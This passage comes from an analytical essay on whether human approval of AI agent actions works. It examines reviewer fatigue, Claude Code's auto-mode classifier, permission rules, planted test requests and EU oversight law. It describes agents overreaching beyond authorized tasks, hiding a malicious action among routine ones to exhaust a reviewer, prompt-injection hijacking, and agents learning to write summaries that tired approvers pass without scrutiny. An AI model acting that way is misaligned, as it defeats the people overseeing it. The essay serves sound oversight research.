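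This result depends on both reviewer fatigue and a guard that is reasonably good at picking out harmless actions. If the 125 actions came in random order and all went to the reviewer, about 52% of the danger would get through, according to the formula. If the guard instead sent 80 of them at random and allowed the rest, 59% would get through, because even a tired reviewer who catches one harmful request in five is better than no reviewer.

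The result depends entirely on an assumed curve. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study to fit the curve to real people. The formula also doesn't account for rest, although attention to security warnings partly recovered overnight in the study by Vance and colleagues. It also assumes that reviewers catch everything at first, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. For reviewers like them, sending fewer requests could at best bring the catch rate back up to about 17%.

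The same curve suggests that an attacker could exploit a cautious guard by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. A guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer uses up the reviewer's capacity of 25 requests after about 28 routine actions. After 50 routine actions, the malicious one gets through about 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% doesn't use up the capacity until about 96 routine actions. Sending fewer requests slows the attack but doesn't prevent it, and it helps only if the guard still sends the malicious action to the reviewer.

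### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of requests people must review by having a model answer most of them. According to Anthropic, tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, run without a check, as do actions allowed by a narrow user rule. Auto mode doesn't apply rules as broad as "any Python command". Edits inside the project also go ahead because the user can review them later through version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier.

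The classifier first gives a bare yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second from 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and the third from 1,000 synthetic attempts. The second pass greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Some of the 52 are in the set because an employee denied them, so the set may underrepresent actions that people overlook.

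The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This keeps the agent from talking it into a bad decision. In our backup example, if the agent rewrote `./backup.sh` during the session, the rewrite is among its tool calls, so the classifier can judge what the script now does, while the developer sees the same line as in the morning. But if the script already existed and the agent only read it, its contents are in a result that the classifier doesn't receive.

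Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and results. Chen and colleagues give another reason to be careful about what a screening model reads. Longer accounts made their models reject more correct recommendations, and the stated reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections was that it was unclear which option a piece of evidence described. Labeling the evidence eliminated that reason and many, but not all, of the wrong rejections. The effect occurred mainly in three open-weight models, and the two Anthropic models were barely affected.

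In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but found something that looked like permission. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting the shared history, or had approved a similar action earlier. A model doesn't get tired, but it can still approve an action because of one reassuring fact, much like the developer whose rule is to allow whatever looks familiar.

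### Auto mode on real work

The 89% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment came from planted commands. To study real work, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

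These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have equal rates of flagged serious harm across all sessions. This is plausible because auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, which gives the pipeline more to flag. But longer sessions also have more chances to go wrong, which makes auto mode's lower figure more impressive.

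I think the bigger problem is that users could choose their mode. Anthropic had advised people to keep carefully reviewing actions by hand for high-stakes infrastructure, so those who followed this advice added the sessions most likely to damage a production system to the manual group. The grading model may also have missed some of the same harms as the classifier. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a given user would more than halve their risk by switching modes.

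Outside tests provide a little more evidence. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permissions bypassed, so auto mode had almost no room to improve the result. The same test is better evidence for screening in OpenAI's Codex, where an automated reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 19% to 6%.

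Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each call by hand, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose and published these customer stories, and they don't show how much such reviews catch. But someone who switches to manual approval for one risky session is expecting trouble, and people seem to catch far more when they expect it.

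Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The reduction for each person may be smaller, because some people run several sessions at once. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four, and with four he would be interrupted about four-ninths as often as someone who ran a single session under the old default.

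Screening could also make the remaining requests more worth reading. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier has the two-pass error rates in the table. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. Someone reviewing only the blocked actions would find harm in about one in six, instead of one in 1,000. Auto mode, however, returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for another way or asks the user. It falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

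A higher share of harmful requests may not be enough to make people strict, either. In the simulated day described earlier, the model passed ten prompts on to people. Seven of these went beyond the task, and people approved nearly half of those seven.

### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Users can also reduce the number of requests by deciding some in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as 34 people who approved every action individually.

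| | Approving every action | Own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing the rules | 142 s | 129 s |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 40% |

The rules clearly reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved could be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The gap was similar among people recruited while the researcher was still assigning groups at random, a practice that later stopped.

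Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which left the decision to the participants. Across the group, the agent attempted 245 actions that went beyond the task. The rules blocked 31, allowed 15, and sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them.

The "ask" rules explain why the policies protected people so little, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. The difference arose at the prompts, where people with rules approved 67% of overreaching actions and people without rules approved 40%. If people with rules had also approved 40% at the prompts, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach overall, as much as people without rules.

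Some of this is a selection effect. People who set a "never" rule for a category didn't get prompts about it, so the people who answered those prompts were more permissive. But that can't be the main reason, because 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead even with the automatic decisions included. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel already protected. We can't tell from the experiment, and people felt similarly in control in every group.

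People also seem reluctant to set a veto they say they want. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. In 56 cases, someone said beforehand that the agent should never take a particular action, then set an "ask" rule that covered it. They approved the action when prompted in 24 of those cases.

The study suggests narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, but doesn't test them. Even a firm rule depends on software to recognize which actions the rule covers. In a simulation, the study's classifier let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

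Standing rules therefore lowered the volume without making any remaining request easier to judge.

### Stating the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested a remedy for complexity instead. In addition to the three prompts described earlier, they tested a fourth, given to a separate group, that contained the same facts as the full log, arranged differently. This prompt quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact call, and stated in a couple of sentences what the call would do given the earlier steps, with links to those steps. For the auditor's file, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reader still had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

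| | Full log | Consequence view |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests denied | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Comprehension score | 77% | 82% |
| Median time | 39 s | 33 s |

With 20 people in each group, the adjusted difference in harmful approvals under the new arrangement could be anything from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

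Reviewers read the consequence view faster than the log, but it took them 33 seconds, about twice as long as the 16 seconds for the short description. For a hundred requests, that is 55 minutes instead of 27. A better prompt can therefore add to reviewers' workload, and they might stop reading it under a deadline.

Everyone in the study saw correct statements. In a separate test, the software that produces them flagged 107 of 120 harmful requests, missed seven, and marked the other six as uncertain. A reviewer who relied on the statements would get no warning about the seven. The software can also screen actions without a human reviewer. When it blocked every action it flagged or marked as uncertain, the number of simulated attacks that did harm fell from 110 of 240 to 13, and the number of legitimate tasks the agents completed fell from 214 of 240 to 206.

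### Clearer traces, surer mistakes

A trace is the record an agent shows of its steps and reasoning. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran three 12-person studies of how people use traces to check a web-browsing agent.

In the first, people used the agent's ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

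The second study tested three summaries of the trace. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People used each summary on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is a poor sign that the answer is correct, because an agent can visit the right page and still misread a price.

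For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared it with the ordinary display. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Those who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the linked checklist and 271 with the ordinary display, though the data are also compatible with no difference. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the linked checklist and 72.9% with the ordinary display.

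That small gain came entirely from people accepting more correct answers. They rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one.

One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark. Hossain and colleagues' consequence view used a separate record of what the agent had done, not the agent's own account. The source of the information may matter more than the layout, but nobody has compared the two directly.

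### Diagrams of finished work

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned an agent's completed run into a diagram with a box for each operation and lines showing where the data went. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed some runs with the diagram and some with only the chat. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

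The diagram helped most when its structure showed the error. In one task, the results should have gone to three spreadsheet pages, but the diagram had only two branches. It helped less when the agent mistook a fictional place in a job applicant's CV for a European one. Three of six people noticed that error with the diagram, compared with two of six without it.

Every run in the study contained an error, so someone who called every run faulty would have scored perfectly. We therefore can't tell whether the diagram helped people recognize errors or just made them more suspicious.

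Accuracy also varied with how people used the information. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23. People who compared sources without the diagram were still right in 6 of 10 sessions. Careful people are probably more likely to compare sources, so their carefulness may explain some of the difference.

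Diagrams and traces like these make finished work easier to judge. They would help reviewers check a code change before merging it, but they come too late to prevent a deletion.

### Checking partway through

An agent can also pause for review at a few points during a task instead of asking about every step or waiting until the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places these checkpoints to minimize total time, based on the chance that each step is correct and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo the steps.

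In one shopping task, the agent took eight steps. Each had an 87.5% chance of being right and took 20 seconds to redo. The chance that all eight were right was about 34%. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 160 seconds redoing all eight. If the user also checks after the fourth step, the agent redoes only four, which takes 80 seconds. But every check also takes time, so checking after every step isn't worthwhile.

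Forty-eight people tried both approaches on simulated agents. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time with checkpoints, because people had fewer steps to think about.

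Checkpoints make each decision simpler. Reviewers make more decisions than they would with one final check, but fewer than if they were asked about every step. Zhou and colleagues measured time, not how often people caught errors, so their results don't show whether the shorter checks caught as many errors as the longer one.

Their model also treats errors as something the agent can fix by trying again. That is true of a mistake in a shopping cart, but not of a deleted archive or an email sent to the wrong person. The researchers suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

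Asking reviewers to approve a whole plan reduces the number of requests the most, but each decision then covers a great many facts. Wang and colleagues describe a design in which one decision about a plan replaces all the step-by-step prompts. They note that the coding agent Devin adds a second check on the finished code.

### Making a quick approval less rewarding

A designer could reduce what reviewers gain by not looking, although none of these remedies changes what they lose when they let harm through. Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, for instance by making them wait or give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that these can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose trying them with agent traces in future work, and nobody seems to have tested them on approval requests yet.

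The theory of effort and accuracy gives some reason to expect that reviewers would be more likely to read a request if the approve button stayed inactive for ten seconds, because ignoring the request would save them no time during those seconds. They could still spend the ten seconds in another window. A prompt that made them type the destination of an upload would be harder to ignore, but it might also teach them to check only the destination.

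A short delay after approval might also help. If the agent waited a few seconds before running an approved deletion, a reviewer who noticed the danger just after approving could still stop it. Similarly, people in Fleck and Mitroff's search task corrected hasty answers.

Such delays are practical only when there are few requests. Waiting ten seconds on each of a hundred requests adds almost 17 minutes. If screening left only five, the developer could spend 33 seconds on each with a consequence view, wait another ten seconds each time, and finish in under four minutes, compared with 27 minutes to approve all hundred from short descriptions. Screening could therefore free enough time to review the remaining requests much better. Those five would probably be harder than average, though, and nobody has tested these measures together.

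## How to tell a working approval step from a rubber stamp

A company that screens requests, rewrites its prompts or adds a delay needs to check whether its reviewers then catch more harmful actions. The approval rate is the figure the company is most likely to have already, but it is a poor test of this.

### What the approval rate hides

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful.

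| Reviewer | Harmful requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all harm, no false denials | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Catches 13.6%, no false denials | 1.4 | 0 | 99.86% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 13.6%, denies 1% of harmless requests | 1.4 | 9.9 | 98.9% |

If at most one request in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, has an approval rate less than a percentage point above a perfect reviewer's. If the weaker reviewer also rejects one harmless request in a hundred, their approval rate falls below the perfect reviewer's, and they look stricter.

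And as with Anthropic's 97% figure, a high rate could also come from a careful reviewer whose agent rarely asks for anything harmful.

### Time, search and disagreement

Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring the quality of review, and list several signs that it is getting worse. One is that reviewers spend less time per request while their approval rate stays the same. Another is that they spend no more time on complicated requests than on simple ones.

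Review times that stay the same as requests get more complex are a better sign of rubber-stamping than review times that fall, because reviewers can get faster for good reasons, such as practice. If a developer needs 7 seconds to check a fact, a request with two relevant facts should take about 14 seconds and one with six about 42. If both take 5 seconds, the developer can't be checking every fact. The timer has to start when the reviewer opens the request, since a figure that includes waiting mostly measures the backlog. Even then, a long review may only mean that the reviewer took a break.

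A log of what the reviewer opened can show that they skipped a check. If an upload's destination appears only in a script, and the developer approved the upload without opening the script, they didn't check the destination this time. If they open such scripts for 30% of requests and approve the rest, they can catch at most about 30% of the harm that shows only in the scripts, assuming harm is no more common in the ones they open. Opening a script doesn't prove that they understood it, as shown by the students who looked at every reading and still confirmed a wrong diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, but they present this as a new, untested proposal.

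They also suggest tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often as a session goes on or requests get more complex. The law firm DLA Piper similarly advises companies to record overrides and analyze the patterns. This is easy to do, but like the approval rate, the disagreement rate may barely change when reviewers catch fewer harmful requests. Suppose reviewers deny 3% of requests, mostly because they want the work done differently, and 1% of requests are harmful. If the share of harmful requests they catch falls from 17% to 5%, denials fall by only 1.2 per 1,000 requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a company would need over 300,000 requests from early in sessions and as many from late in sessions. A larger fall in disagreement would be easier to detect, but it could just mean that the agent had improved.

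### Planting test requests

A more direct method is to plant requests that look harmful but do nothing if the reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and Anthropic's experiment relied on them. Because a company knows which requests it planted, it can calculate what share of them reviewers catch.

The number of planted requests it needs is about

1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m²

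where *c* is the catch rate and *m* the margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96. Halving the margin takes 384. To detect a fall from 17% to 5% with the same 80% chance as before, the company would need about 100 planted requests from early in sessions and 100 from late in them, which is far more practical than 300,000 ordinary ones.

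Testing one person 96 times still takes 96 working days if they review 100 requests a day and one in 100 is planted. A team of ten working at the same rate would finish in two weeks, but the results would show the team's average and very little about any one member.

The alternative is an audit, in which a second person re-examines past decisions. Audits cover real harmful requests, so they don't depend on whether the tests are realistic. But if one request in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor would have to review about 96,000 requests to find 96 harmful ones, which would take 1,120 hours at 42 seconds each.

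Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a harmful test request could be given a break, a different task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer needs any of these, since one who catches 84% of harmful requests will still miss about one test in six.

### Fake weapons at the airport

Airports have the most experience with planted tests. Their X-ray systems project a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the security officer reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require these tests, and that airports also use them to identify officers who detect too few threats.

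*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how many tests it takes to distinguish good airport officers from weak ones. It analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers had seen at one European airport over four years. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the tests were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between officers and the rest from chance.

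A score of 0.7 is good enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the individual. The standard formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test fitted their data, and it implies about 170 tests for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. A developer who met one planted request a day would need about eight months of work to reach even the lower figure. (Approval requests may vary more or less in difficulty than bags do, so these numbers are only a rough guide.)

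The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 of these covert tests. Earlier evidence was mixed, with one study finding a modest correlation in one data set and none in another. The new result is good evidence that scores on planted images reflect how well officers catch real items, but it doesn't show that planting the images made officers better at catching them.

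Even airports have trouble making tests realistic: Buser and colleagues report that officers in an earlier study thought about a third of the planted images had visible flaws and looked unrealistic. A test request could be just as easy to spot, such as a command to wipe the whole disk while the agent is changing the color of a button. A better test would change one fact in a real request, such as the destination of an upload. Some tests should show the harm in the command itself and others only in a script or an earlier step, because people's catch rates for these differ so much. Planting harmless versions of the same requests would also help measure false denials.

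### What planting does to the reviewer

Planted tests make harm seem more common than it is. Airports usually plant images in 1% to 4% of bags, and the airport in the study used 2.9%, while real bombs are extremely rare. This is partly deliberate, because people miss rare targets more often and airports hope that frequent fake ones will keep officers looking.

The earlier signal-detection example suggests how large the effect could be. A reviewer who treats a miss as ten times worse than a false denial catches 10% of harmful requests when one request in 1,000 is harmful, and 44% when one in 100 is. If planted tests raise the apparent rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and the reviewer can't tell the tests from real requests, they should catch 44% of the real harmful requests too. They would also wrongly deny about one harmless request in 60, instead of one in 2,000.

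The measured catch rate therefore holds only while the company keeps planting tests. A company that ran tests for a month, measured 44% and stopped could expect the rate to drift back towards 10%. The model may also overstate how much planting helps, because radiologists still missed 30% of cancers when researchers had raised the cancer rate to about 1%.

Planting test threats among the requests also gives reviewers more reason to look. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that better AI can weaken the economic incentives for oversight. Suppose an employer pays reviewers only for catches, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a 42-second review always reveals the harm. The employer would have to pay nearly 12 hours' wages per catch to make reviewing worthwhile. If the agent became ten times safer, that would rise to 117 hours' wages. With enough tests to make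 one request in 100 a real or planted threat, 70 minutes' wages per catch would be enough.

Airport officers learn immediately whether an item they reported was planted. The European Union requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize officers based on their scores. People who review AI agents' approval requests normally get no comparable feedback, training or incentives.

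Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to improve their score on it. For example, reviewers who know that their employer logs opened files can open every file without reading any. Planted tests are harder to cheat if reviewers can't easily recognize them.

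### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues make the wider claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge argued that as a machine takes over more of a task, its operators practice less and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue, roughly, that using AI weakens the skills and critical thinking people need to supervise an agent, so people who supervise agents for long enough will get worse at it.

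The evidence is mostly about the first step and mostly from other kinds of work. The paper cites an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies after exposure to AI, an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing focus. None of these measures how many harmful actions people catch before and after months of supervising agents, and the essay experiment doesn't show that anyone lost the ability to judge a shell command.

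The studies of code reviewers and programmers described earlier don't settle the question, because neither followed people's ability to find faults over months.

A critic could say that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize. That is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise, but it isn't evidence that people's ability to supervise them declines.

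Researchers could test whether reviewers are losing their skill by giving them planted requests both in their normal queue and in a session where they are told to look for a problem and given plenty of time. Reviewers who miss a request in the queue but catch it in the session still have the skill and aren't using it. If reviewers gradually do worse in both settings, and people who kept doing the work by hand don't, that would be much stronger evidence that skill is eroding. The choice of remedy depends on the result, because the regular practice without AI that the paper recommends does little for reviewers who still have the skill.

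The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper proposes checking for this by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue. The mechanism is plausible, since training on approval rewards whatever gets approved, but the paper doesn't measure it in approval requests.

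### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system must enable the people assigned to oversight to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

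A provider could explain automation bias clearly in its training material, and reviewers who understood it could still approve most dangerous commands. The article sets no catch rate and doesn't mention planted tests. A regulator might read "effectively" as requiring some evidence that oversight works, but the text doesn't specify what kind. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

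The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs include review times and denials, a deployer could use them to calculate several of the measures above.

These duties cover only high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but a coding agent that frees disk space normally wouldn't. Most of the approval requests that researchers have studied so far therefore seem to fall outside Article 14.

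Neither article applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. Agents change often, so whether the rules cover an existing agent may depend on which updates count as significant.

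The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a law can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that they can still tell when to. This is true of a law that requires a stop button, but less so of one that requires reviewers to be tested, which European aviation rules already come close to doing.

### More requests than anyone can review

Even a skilled and willing reviewer can run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for real review as

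V × L ≤ C

where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time each needs and *C* the reviewers' available time. If the load stays above capacity, Naito argues, review becomes nominal, meaning that approvals continue but the examination behind them doesn't. The developer with 15 minutes for 100 requests is far past that limit.

Naito also explains that an organization may not notice because it learns only about the errors its reviewers detect. Out of 10 harmful requests, a reviewer who catches 84% reports about eight, and an overloaded one who catches 13.6% reports one or two. A manager could mistake the lower count for proof that the agent had become safer.

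If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only about 2.6 years. This follows from the arithmetic, but Naito describes the model as uncalibrated, and nobody has measured reviewers' capacity for approval requests.

The argument also depends on conditions that many users of agents can change. Naito has in mind institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may file and errors can do severe harm. A company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them or screen their requests with a model. Naito objects that someone would then have to verify the model, and that a person who relies on an unverified one certifies what nobody has reviewed. But a company can test the model with planted requests, as it would test a human reviewer, without rechecking every decision.

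Having enough time doesn't guarantee real review either, as the low catch rate early in Anthropic's sessions suggests.

### Who answers for the approval

When an approved action does harm, the record names the person who approved it. Naito's earlier preprint, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), applies Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to this reviewer, who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

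Articles 14 and 26 spread the duties more widely than the name on the approval record suggests. The provider is responsible for a design that people can oversee, and the deployer for giving reviewers the support they need. An employer who allowed 15 minutes for 70 minutes of checking would have a hard time arguing that it had given that support. Neither article decides who pays for the damage after a bad approval. For agents outside the high-risk categories, responsibility depends on other law and on contracts.

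It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have done differently. A reviewer with a clear prompt and a minute to read it could have denied the request. A reviewer whose employer set an impossible quota could at most have refused to work that way, and one whose prompt hid the effect of a command may have had no reason to suspect anything. Developers who supervise their own agents, by contrast, often choose how many agents to run and how quickly to answer, though not what the prompt contains.

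Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. It would also help to store with each approval what the prompt displayed, how long the reviewer had it open and how many other requests were waiting. An investigator could then judge whether anyone in that position could have reviewed the request properly.
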